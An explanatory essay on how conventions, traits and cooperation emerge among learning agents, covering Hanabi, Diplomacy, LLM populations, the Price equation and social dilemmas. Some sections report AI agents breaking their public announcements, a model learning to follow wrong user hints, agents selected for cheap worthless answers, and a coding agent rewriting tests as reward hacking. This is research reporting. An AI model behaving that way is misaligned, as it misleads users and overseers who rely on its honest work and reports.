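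In a test called cross-play, researchers pair the sender from one training run with the receiver from another. Half of these pairs share a code by chance and always succeed, while the other half always fail. The average score is 0.5, no better than guessing, although every agent scored 1 with its own partner.

### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Hints can also carry extra meanings. For example, an agent might name a colour to tell its partner to play the newest card.

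Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how badly such codes work with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a strong self-play method scored about 24 with the partners they had trained with, but averaged 2.5 with agents from other runs of the same method.

The researchers' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels one partner's view of the game during training. Hanabi's five colours can be swapped in 120 ways without changing the rules. If φ is one of these relabellings, the agent maximises

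*J*(π) = E[score of π paired with φ(π)]

where E is the average over all relabellings. In the signalling game, relabelling makes each code fail half the time, so training no longer favours either one.

An agent trained with other-play looks for strategies that need no arbitrary choice. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, which earns 1 with a training partner but only about 0.11 on average with a stranger trained separately by self-play. Other-play selects the tenth lever, the only one that two strangers can both single out, and earns 0.9.

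In Hanabi, the researchers combined other-play with an auxiliary task, in which the network also learned to predict whether its own cards were playable:

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 22.1 |

The problem doesn't show up at all in the first column. The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, so swapped colours can't explain all of the failure. Other-play also requires designers to know a game's symmetries, which is easy for coloured cards but much harder for a kitchen or a conversation.

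Some of the gain carried over to games with people. In a small trial with 20 human players, agents trained with other-play and the auxiliary task averaged about 15.8 points, compared with 9.2 for self-play agents.

### Overcooked and varied partners

In Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn points by delivering soups. Most of the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. An agent trained with a copy of itself can come to rely on its partner always taking the same route at the same moment, which human partners don't do.

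Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play, which varies the partners without requiring anyone to list a game's symmetries:

1. Train 32 pairs of agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save three versions from each run: one from the start of training, one that scores about half as much as the final version, and the final version itself.
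3. Train a new agent with these 96 frozen partners.

Partners from different training runs follow different conventions, and early versions of those partners have little skill. The partners never adapt, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

In a study with 114 people and five kitchen layouts, human–agent teams scored higher when the agent was trained by fictitious co-play than when it was trained by ordinary self-play, in a population of agents, or with a model that imitated human players. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agents as partners. Training with early versions of partners mattered a great deal, because agents trained only with finished partners did worse. Human partners therefore seem to vary in skill as well as in conventions.

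### Diplomacy and human expectations

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. All players move at once, and an attack usually needs another player's support, so players have to cooperate with their rivals to do well.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee doesn't hold with seven players. There may be many equilibria, and a strategy from one can fail among players who follow another.

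Agents trained by self-play can misjudge how people will act. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 coins, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder trained only to maximize its winnings learns to accept one coin, so the proposer learns to offer one. People often reject such offers as unfair, but the proposer has only trained with a responder that accepts them.

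In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk, using no data from human games. They found that its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human data. More self-play might have made it better at playing with copies of itself without making it better at predicting people.

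Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, instead added a penalty for departing from human play. They first trained a policy τ to imitate human games. The agent then chooses a policy π that maximises

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ Σ π(*a*) ln[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)]

Here *u*(π) is the expected payoff, and the sum over all actions *a*, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from human behaviour. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for this departure. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/λ).

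Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, although B's reward is 0.1 higher. With λ = 1, the agent chooses B 11% of the time and plays almost like a person. With λ = 0.1 it chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it almost always does. With a high λ, the agent copies human mistakes along with human conventions, while a very low λ brings back the original problem. The agent also uses the formula to predict the other players, who are likely to play roughly as people do but avoid obvious blunders.

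Meta's researchers then also used this penalty during self-play. They entered two such agents, both named Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Cicero, a 2022 agent that also negotiated in writing, used the same kind of penalty. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Cicero's results also depended on its language model, so they are weaker evidence of the penalty's effect than the results of the Diplodocus tournament, which had no written negotiation.

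### Conventions among language-model agents

Language model agents may share some conventions from the start because they learn from much of the same human text. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied what happens when that text suggests no obvious convention. Their main experiments used groups of 24 agents, and others used up to 200. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list, typically of ten letters. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last few encounters and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group.

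Groups settled on one name. The models' parameters never changed, so the convention existed only in the agents' memories and in how the agents responded to those memories.

Some names won more often than others, even when single agents without a history showed no preference between them. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. A simplified model shows how it can arise. When an agent using name A meets one using name B, the B agent switches in 30% of meetings, the A agent switches in 25%, and neither switches in the rest. If a group of 24 starts evenly split, A takes over about 90% of the time. In a group of 200, it is nearly certain to. Testing one agent's first choice would not reveal the bias, because it comes from how agents react to a mismatch.

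The researchers also added committed agents that always used a rival name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group abandoned its established convention. The share needed ranged from a few percent of the group to about two thirds, depending on the language model and on which name the group had adopted. A threshold measured in one population therefore does not reliably predict the threshold in another.

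The problem of strangers also arises when groups mix different models. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. Before acting, every agent wrote a private plan and then made a public announcement. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each to order an expensive meal.

Groups running on Llama-4-Maverick broke their announcements 98.4% of the time. Unexpectedly, they announced expensive orders and then ordered cheap meals, earning 2.99 each out of the 3.00 available when everyone orders cheaply. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements almost as often (96.7%), but they announced cheap orders and then ordered the expensive meal, earning 2.00 each. Among the Llama agents, announcing an expensive order therefore reliably signalled a cheap one to anyone who knew to reverse the announcement.

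Shi and colleagues report that in mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. Differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. But in the restaurant game, an agent that orders the expensive meal while the others order cheap ones gets a higher payoff than they do, even if every agent ignores the announcements. A payoff gap in that game therefore doesn't by itself show that the models misunderstood each other.

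## How traits spread that nobody rewarded

A private code spreads in training because it earns reward with a familiar partner, even though it fails with strangers. A trait can also spread without earning any reward if the agents that have it do well for some other reason.

Animal breeders knew of this effect long before anyone trained a neural network. Darwin warned in *On the Origin of Species* that breeders who select for one trait will almost certainly change other parts of the animal by accident. The usual example today is the silver fox experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959.

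### Belyaev's foxes

As Dugatkin (2018) recounts in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, Belyaev's team tested hundreds of foxes in every generation and bred from the tamest 10%, selecting for no other trait. Within six generations, some foxes licked the experimenters' hands and wagged their tails when people approached. In less than a decade, some also had floppy ears and curly tails, and by the fifteenth generation their stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes.

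In biology, correlated traits are traits that vary together across individuals. If tamer foxes also tend to have floppier ears, breeding from the tamest foxes makes floppy ears more common. Belyaev suspected a genetic link but had no mechanism to explain it. According to one later proposal, selection for tameness reduces the number of certain migrating embryonic cells that help form glands, fur and cartilage.

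The evidence for this account is weaker than its fame suggests. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Canadian farm foxes already included friendly animals, animals with white patches and a few with floppy ears. Lord and colleagues argue that a trait counts as a by-product of selection for tameness only if it meets three conditions:

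- It appears, or rises quickly, when the selection starts.
- It is clearly more common in the selected population than in an unselected one.
- Within the selected population, the tamer animals are more likely to have it.

They found no trait in the foxes that met all three. White patches occurred in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears stayed floppy unusually late in 0.23% and 0.17%, which is hardly a difference. There were no data on whether tamer foxes had more of any of these traits.

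Chance is another possible explanation. In a small breeding population, a trait can become common because a few parents happened to carry it. Lord and colleagues consider this enough to explain even large differences between the two groups. But Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) report in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* that the breeders occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit such effects, so the matter isn't settled.

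Kistner and colleagues measured 73 skulls from tame farm foxes, unselected farm foxes and wild foxes. By their measure of skull shape, both farmed groups differed from the wild foxes about two and a half times as much as they differed from each other. A researcher who compared only tame and wild foxes could therefore have mistaken changes shared by both farmed groups for effects of selection for tameness.

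The same three problems arise with AI agents: a trait may have been present from the start, spread by luck, or come from something other than selection. An equation that the American scientist George Price published in 1970 helps separate them.

### The Price equation

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that the derivation needs only definitions. Suppose agent *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of the population and has a trait value *z*ᵢ. After one round of copying, its copies make up a share *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the agent's fitness. A fitness of 1.2 means that its share has grown by 20%. Because the shares must add up to 1, the average of *w* is always 1.

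Copies needn't be exact. If the copies of agent *i* have an average trait value of *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ, the new average of the trait is

Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ)

Subtracting the old average, Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, gives the change:

Δ*z̄* = (Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ) + Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢΔ*z*ᵢ

The part in brackets is the average of *w* times *z*, minus the average of *z*. Since the average of *w* is 1, that is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The result is the Price equation:

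Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance is the selection term. The other term, transmission, is the average difference between copies and their parents, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves. If the trait is fitness itself and every copy is exact, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness, as in the earlier case of constant payoffs. Biologists can also split the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them, which matters for the evolution of cooperation.

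Suppose half the agents in a population have a trait (*z* = 1) and half don't (*z* = 0). Those with the trait leave 1.2 copies each on average, and the others leave 0.8. The covariance between the trait and the number of copies is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so with exact copying the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%.

This calculation applies regardless of why the agents with the trait left more copies. For example, if customers pay for checked arithmetic, and the polite agents all happen to check theirs, politeness spreads exactly as fast as checking does.

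The association needn't be perfect either. If 70% of the agents that check their sums are polite, against 30% of those that don't, the share of polite agents rises from 50% to 54% in one round. If the percentages were equal in both groups, the share wouldn't change. To find out whether a trait causes success, someone has to change the trait and keep everything else the same. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment of this kind, in which Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds and found that these males mated more successfully.

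Inexact copying can outweigh selection. If a quarter of the copies made from agents with the trait lose it, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.25) = −0.15. Adding the selection term of 0.10 gives a change of −0.05, so the trait falls from 50% to 45% even though selection favours it.

### A market that charged for words

Pilgrim and colleagues also built a second version of their arithmetic market, which produced a trait that nobody had rewarded. The two versions differed only in the payment rule. An agent still received 100 units for any answer, but it paid 1 unit for each token it wrote instead of a fine for errors. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models produce text, and providers usually charge by the token.

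In the first round, agents wrote 309 tokens on average and lost 209 units. At that rate, an agent's starting balance of 1,000 units ran out in the fifth round. By the last round, the average had fallen to 160 tokens. At that length, agents still lost 60 units per round, but selection depends only on doing better than the others, and agents that lost units more slowly survived longer.

Accuracy meanwhile fell from 37% to 10%. The payment rule neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. The table compares the last round of this market with the last rounds of the market that fined errors and of the control, which had no selection. All figures are averages over ten runs, and all three versions began with an accuracy of 37% or 38% and about 310 tokens per answer.

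| In round 25 | Fine for errors | No selection | Charge for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 67% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer | 443 | 383 | 160 |
| Founding prompts that still had descendants | 5.1 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Share of agents descended from the leading founder | 47% | 32% | 93% |

The evolved prompts help explain the change. In the market with fines for errors, late prompts instructed agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations. Where tokens cost money, one late prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included the words "Silence is mandatory". The experimenters had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent that didn't write out its working had to multiply five-digit numbers without intermediate steps.

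Pilgrim and colleagues then compared average accuracy and average token use across all 1,751 agents that had answered at least one problem. Agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation was about the same within each version of the experiment, and was 0.78 even without selection, so selection didn't create it. It comes from the way the language model does arithmetic. The fox experiment lacks this kind of evidence, which links two traits in individuals and not only in population averages.

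Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task for its well-known link between written working and accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how an unrewarded trait changes when a rewarded one does, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted the result. They mention a less obvious link found in earlier work, in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated ways.

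### Why the control matters

When the experimenters choose agents at random, fitness has no systematic connection with any trait. The covariance between fitness and a trait may be positive or negative in a particular run by chance, but it averages to zero over many runs. Any consistent change must then come from transmission, which here means the way the language model rewrites prompts. Consistent change from this source is called mutation bias.

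Mutation bias may explain the control's rise in accuracy, if that rise was more than chance. The rewriting instruction allowed the model to add or remove constraints, and if the model tends to add more than it removes, prompts will grow more careful regardless of what the market rewards. Without the control, the full 57-point rise in accuracy in the market that fined errors would have been credited to selection.

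The control also changes how the other results look:

- The agents that paid for tokens ended at 10%, when rewriting alone would if anything have raised their accuracy. Selection probably had to work against the bias, so comparing their final score with the control's 67% gives a better idea of its strength than comparing it with the 37% they started from.
- In the market that fined errors, agents wrote more tokens by the end, but not significantly more than in the control. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore don't attribute that rise to selection.

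Subtracting the control's result from a market's result doesn't exactly measure the effect of selection, because the two versions rewrote different prompts at different rates. The control replaced 48 agents in a typical run, while the market that fined errors replaced only about 19. The control therefore had more opportunity to benefit if repeated rewriting raises accuracy, but the market still finished 27 points higher.

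Experiments without such a control are harder to interpret. In the donation game by Vallinder and Hughes, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that this could reflect a bias in how new agents write their strategies rather than the survival of generous ones. Researchers who use language models to evolve computer programs have the same concern. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) removes selection to study where a language model's repeated rewriting leads by itself and how much the variety of programs shrinks.

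### When one founder takes over

Because every newcomer has one parent, Pilgrim and colleagues could trace each agent back to one of the 20 founders. Even without selection, only 6.7 founders on average had descendants at the end, so a founder's traits could become common by chance, whether or not they were useful.

Charging for tokens had a much stronger effect. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. The turnover rate doesn't explain this, because an average of 1.99 agents went bankrupt per round, and the control removed two per round at random.

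A takeover of this kind can spread any quirk in the winning prompt to the whole population. If the founder that used the fewest tokens also had a brusque tone, all the agents would descend from a brusque ancestor. Later rewriting might remove the quirk, but selection would do so only if the quirk cost money or if some agents lacked it and did better for another reason. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't measure any such quirks.

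The experiment also used only one language model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot run. Agents never traded, talked or set prices, so the market was close to an ordinary evolutionary search with money as the score. The two markets differed in both the fine for errors and the charge for tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two rules. The researchers didn't test a market that had both. Most real customers would stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result applies better to work that customers can't or don't check.

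### The same equation inside one model

A language model doesn't leave offspring, but training does change how likely it is to give each possible answer. Soubki and colleagues treat every pair of an input and an output as a member of a population. The pair's share is its probability, and its fitness is the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

ω = Pr(after the update) / Pr(before the update)

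The trait level *T*, defined at the start as the average trait score over all pairs, then obeys the Price equation:

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ωΔ*s*)

If a trait, such as flattery, is visible in the text, a given answer has the same score *s* whichever version of the model wrote it. The transmission term is then zero, so only selection among answers can change the trait. When a trait that the reward doesn't target rises or falls in this way, Soubki and colleagues call it trait hitchhiking.

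The first test of the idea used an artificial problem with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which determined its chance of earning reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when good answers had it more often than bad ones, and less common when bad answers had it more often, even though the rewards were exactly the same in both cases.

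#### Following a hint

In the sycophancy experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a user's guess at the answer. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the guess was right during training, from 10% to 90%. They also trained a version without guesses. They repeated every condition three times, with 100 updates per run.

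They then tested all the models on questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answer.

This pattern makes sense for a model that is poor at arithmetic and has no room to write out its working. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. Copying a hint that is right half the time doubles that rate, while copying one that is right 25% of the time gains nothing. When hints were right only 10% of the time, a guessing model could have raised its success rate to 30% by avoiding the hinted option, but the models didn't learn to do so.

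Unlike the trait in the artificial problem, following hints was therefore useful. It helped the model find correct answers during training and became a fault only when the hints turned bad. Soubki and colleagues count both cases as hitchhiking because the reward doesn't specify either trait, and the equation doesn't distinguish between them. The difference matters to developers because a useful shortcut will keep its advantage as long as training contains situations where it works.

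#### Features inside the network

Traits can also be internal. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school-level word problems, again rewarding only correct answers. They examined one of the model's middle layers with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate features. Out of 32,768 features, they followed five that were most active when the model answered correctly, five that were most active when it answered wrongly, and five with no clear relation to correctness.

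To keep the transmission term at zero, the researchers trained only the later layers, so a given text always produced the same activity where they measured it. Over 20 updates, features associated with correct answers generally rose and those associated with wrong answers generally fell. For each update, the researchers estimated the change in each feature from the covariance and measured it separately on new answers. The correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98.

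The Price equation is true by definition, so a calculation over every possible answer would have matched the real change perfectly. The 0.98 is therefore evidence only that a sample of 512 answers per update gives a good estimate of that change.

In a further version of the experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained all the layers, so the same text could produce different activity before and after an update. For the five features associated with correct answers, the transmission term was on average more than half the size of the observed change. One of these features fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates of one run. Selection raised it by 0.10, because answers that activated the feature became more likely. Transmission lowered it by 0.15, because the network changed how strongly it responded to the same answers. Anyone who tracked only the total would have concluded that training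 selected against this feature. The exact sizes are uncertain because the estimate rested on very few effective samples, but new measurements in all three runs confirmed that the two terms had opposite signs.

Soubki and colleagues suggest that hitchhiking may be one cause of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more broadly. Their experiments don't test that suggestion.

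### How hitchhiking differs from reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in the reward to earn it without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a coding agent that has to pass a set of tests might rewrite the tests. Fixing the flaw removes the advantage. A hitchhiking trait can spread even when the reward has no such flaw. Belyaev measured tameness and got tame foxes, and any change in their ears that came with it would not have been a way to cheat on the tameness test.

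The market that charged for tokens is an intermediate case. Agents collected payment for worthless answers, which resembles reward hacking, but neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts knew the payment rule, so they could not have exploited it deliberately. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the result as similar to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks predicts, except that no agent pursued its own interest. The market paid for wrong answers, and selection favoured agents that profited from this flaw.

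This limits what a developer can learn by questioning agents or reading their reasoning. An agent that schemes to avoid work may reveal its scheming in what it writes, but the silent calculators had no plan to reveal because each was following its instructions.

### An account, not a forecast

The Price equation describes a change that has already happened, so Soubki and colleagues needed the model from before and after each update to calculate ω. Gardner reports that critics have compared the equation to footballers saying their team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that this answer is useful to someone who doesn't know the aim of the game, and that the equation's main value is to define selection, not to predict its results.

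A forecast also needs an assumption about how the covariance will change. In the polite agents example, 70% of the agents that check their sums are polite. Politeness spreads until only checkers are left, then stays at 70% because polite agents no longer leave more copies than rude ones. Someone who had seen only the rise from 50% to 54% couldn't have predicted that limit.

Similarly, the features inside the network did most of their moving in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy on the word problems kept rising for much longer, from about 16% early in training to 63% at the end. Soubki and colleagues measured each feature's correlation with correct answers only once, before training. That correlation generally indicated which way a feature would move, but not how far, and some of the features chosen because they had no such correlation also moved for a while.

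## When competition selects aggression and when it selects cooperation

The Price equation can show that helpful agents left fewer copies than aggressive ones, but not why. The reason is usually the payoffs, above all whether an agent that helps others gets anything back.

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by exploiting the others although all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs:

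| Payoff to a player who | if the other cooperates | if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| defects | 4 | 1 |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn 1 each and two cooperators earn 3 each. Leibo and colleagues separate two temptations to defect. Greed is the temptation to earn 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and fear is the temptation to earn 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The Hawk-Dove game has only greed, so selection there leads to a mix of aggressive and peaceful players. A stag hunt has only fear, so players have no reason to switch from whatever the rest of the group already does, whether that is cooperating or defecting.

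Suppose a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, and a share *x* cooperates. A cooperator earns 3*x* on average and a defector earns 3*x* + 1, so the replicator equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)

Cooperators lose share in every mixed population. As their share *x* shrinks from 99% to 1%, the average payoff, 1 + 2*x*, falls from almost 3 to almost 1.

Learning also leads to defection. Geng and colleagues prove that when learners play such a game only once with each partner, mutual defection is the only outcome in which every agent is choosing its best reply. They also describe how agents that start with optimistic estimates of what cooperation earns can keep cooperating mostly because they rarely try anything else, which can mislead experimenters. With the payoffs above, this false cooperation can persist until agents act at random more than 42% of the time.

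### What can make cooperation pay

The payoffs in the table come from a game in which each player starts with 1 and can give up *c* = 1 to give the other player *b* = 3. The ratio *c*/*b*, here one third, is the threshold in several of the conditions that favour cooperation.

Repetition can favour cooperation. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates gains *b* − *c* in every round, while an agent that defects gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. If the agent values each round at γ times the one before it, cooperation yields more when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ) > *b*, which simplifies to γ > *c*/*b*. However, a single accidental defection ends cooperation with this partner permanently. The simulated learners of Geng and colleagues settled instead on a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which returns to cooperation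 after both players have defected. This strategy sustains cooperation only if agents are somewhat more patient, with γ above *c*/(*b* − *c*), which is one half when *b* = 3*c*.

Reputation can sustain cooperation when agents rarely meet twice. If an agent knows a stranger's reputation with probability *q*, helping only those in good standing is stable when γ*q* > *c*/*b*. With γ = 0.9, agents need to know the reputations of about 37% of the strangers they meet. Under the simplest reputation rule, an agent that refuses to help a known defector loses its own good standing. Better rules treat that refusal as justified.

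Agents may also be able to choose their partners. If a fraction *r* of meetings pair like with like and the rest are random, then by the payoffs in the table, cooperators out-earn defectors when *r* exceeds one third. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes five mechanisms listed by the biologist Martin Nowak. Two of them, helping relatives and living in clusters, also bring cooperators together.

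Punishment works by taking more from a defector than the defector gains by defecting, which in this table means more than 1 per meeting. But punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff. Agents that cooperate but leave the punishing to others avoid that loss, so punishers can lose population share to them.

Group size matters too. Geng and colleagues analyse groups of *k* agents that pay into a common pot. The pot multiplies contributions by a factor *r*₁ while the shared environment is healthy and by a smaller factor *r*₂ once it has degraded. Every defector raises the risk of degradation, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Provided the loss from degradation is large enough, full cooperation is stable if

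*k* < *r*₁ + γ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

With factors of 3 and 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4.35, so a group of four can sustain cooperation, but not a group of five.

### Scarcity, foresight and aggression

In the table, an agent defects by picking a row, but an agent with a body has to learn how to defect, which can be hard. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied this using Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples on a grid for 1 point each. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so any aggression is emergent. Each agent had its own neural network and learned for 40 million steps, and no agents were copied.

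The agents fired at each other more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, aggression brought no advantage and agents didn't learn it. The researchers then paired policies trained in peaceful and harsh settings and recorded what each earned against the other. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

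In a companion game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal. Both earn a reward if they are close to the prey when it is caught, and hunting together earns a larger reward than hunting alone. The harder skill to learn is cooperation in Wolfpack and hitting a moving rival in Gathering. Agents with larger neural networks learned the harder skill better in each game, so they were more cooperative in Wolfpack and more aggressive in Gathering.

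Foresight made agents less cooperative in both games. This is compatible with the rule that cooperation requires patience, because patience favours whichever behaviour has delayed benefits. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient agents have reason to cooperate because defectors face retaliation later. In Gathering, they have reason to fire at their rivals, which takes time now but brings an undisturbed supply of apples later.

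Scarcity had a less clear effect on language models given no further training. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a small grid where they could gather food, trade or attack, and varied how much food each agent used per turn. Trades peaked at 29 when agents used 5 units per turn, compared with 11 or 12 at 2 units and 8 at 7 units. Pasichnyk concludes that medium pressure is best for cooperation. But at the harshest setting nearly all the agents were dead within 20 turns, while the gentlest runs lasted 60, so the harshest setting had about twice as many trades per turn as the gentlest. Attacks fell from around 80 to 19 partly because the harsher runs ended sooner. Pasichnyk also ran most settings only once.

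### Competition between groups

Defectors can win inside every group while cooperators gain ground in the population as a whole. Consider two groups of ten agents:

| | Cooperators | Copies each | Defectors | Copies each | Cooperators' share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 80% | 76% |
| Group B | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 20% | 11% |
| Both | 10 | | 10 | | 50% | 57% |

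A defector leaves half a copy more than a cooperator in each group, so cooperators lose share within both groups. But group A leaves 21 copies and group B leaves 9, and 17 of those 30 come from cooperators, so their overall share rises. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The Price equation describes it if we treat whole groups as the members of the population, as *The Price Equation Program* does. Let *P* be the share of cooperators in a group, and let *W* be the average number of copies per agent in the group, divided by the average for everyone. Then

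Δ*P̄* = Cov(*W*, *P*) + E(*W*Δ*P*)

The covariance measures selection between groups, and the other term measures selection within them. Agents leave an average of 2.1 copies each in group A, 0.9 in group B and 1.5 overall, so *W* is 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The covariance is ½(1.4 × 0.8) + ½(0.6 × 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.12. The share of cooperators changes by −0.038 within A and −0.089 within B, and the average of these changes, weighted by *W*, is −0.053. The two terms add up to 0.067, which is the rise in the overall share of cooperators from 50% to about 57%.

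The gain doesn't last by itself. In the table, the number of copies a cooperator leaves is 2.5 times the cooperators' share of its group, and a defector leaves half a copy more. If this pattern continues and the two groups never mix, the overall share of cooperators peaks at 64% after three rounds and drops below half in the sixth. By then nearly the whole population is in group A, so there is almost no variation left between groups, while defectors are still gaining within it. For cooperation to last, something must keep making groups different, such as cooperators seeking each other out or a few agents splitting off to found new groups.

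Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, draws the stricter conclusion that we should expect groups to look designed for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them, as when all the members are clones. Otherwise selection can favour traits that harm the group. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* adds that biologists can often describe the same process as selection between groups or as help among relatives, so choosing one description doesn't show what caused a trait to spread.

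#### Rewards that evolve

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on learning agents at DeepMind. They trained a population of 50 agents, which played in groups of five. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking them too quickly ruins the orchard.

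An agent learned from its own points plus an inner reward. A small neural network calculated the inner reward from how much each of the five players had recently earned, so it could make an agent enjoy or resent the success of others. These reward networks evolved by copying and random change. The researchers varied who evolved what, and who played with whom:

| Inner reward | Groups | Points the group earned |
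|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators together | The same |
| Each agent's own, selected by its own points | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent's own, selected by its own points | Cooperators together | High in both |
| One for all five players, selected by the group's points | Random | Equally high |

Grouping cooperators together didn't help without an inner reward, probably because agents that learn only from their own points keep learning to be selfish. Agents without an inner reward also failed despite being able to punish others, since in every version an agent could give up 1 point to take 50 from another player.

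The group form of the Price equation explains why the last version worked. All five players had the same reward network, so there were no differences within the group for selection to act on. Only selection between groups remained, which is Gardner's condition. The agents' policies still competed for individual points.

Different reward networks evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find the success of others rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule to stop overpicking. But Wang and colleagues gave agents exact knowledge of one another's earnings, and no agent could refuse the shared reward. Agents that belong to rival companies would lack that knowledge and could refuse the shared reward.

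### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does (recounted in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*). This allows a subtle form of aggression called extortion, in which the player claims the larger share of every gain.

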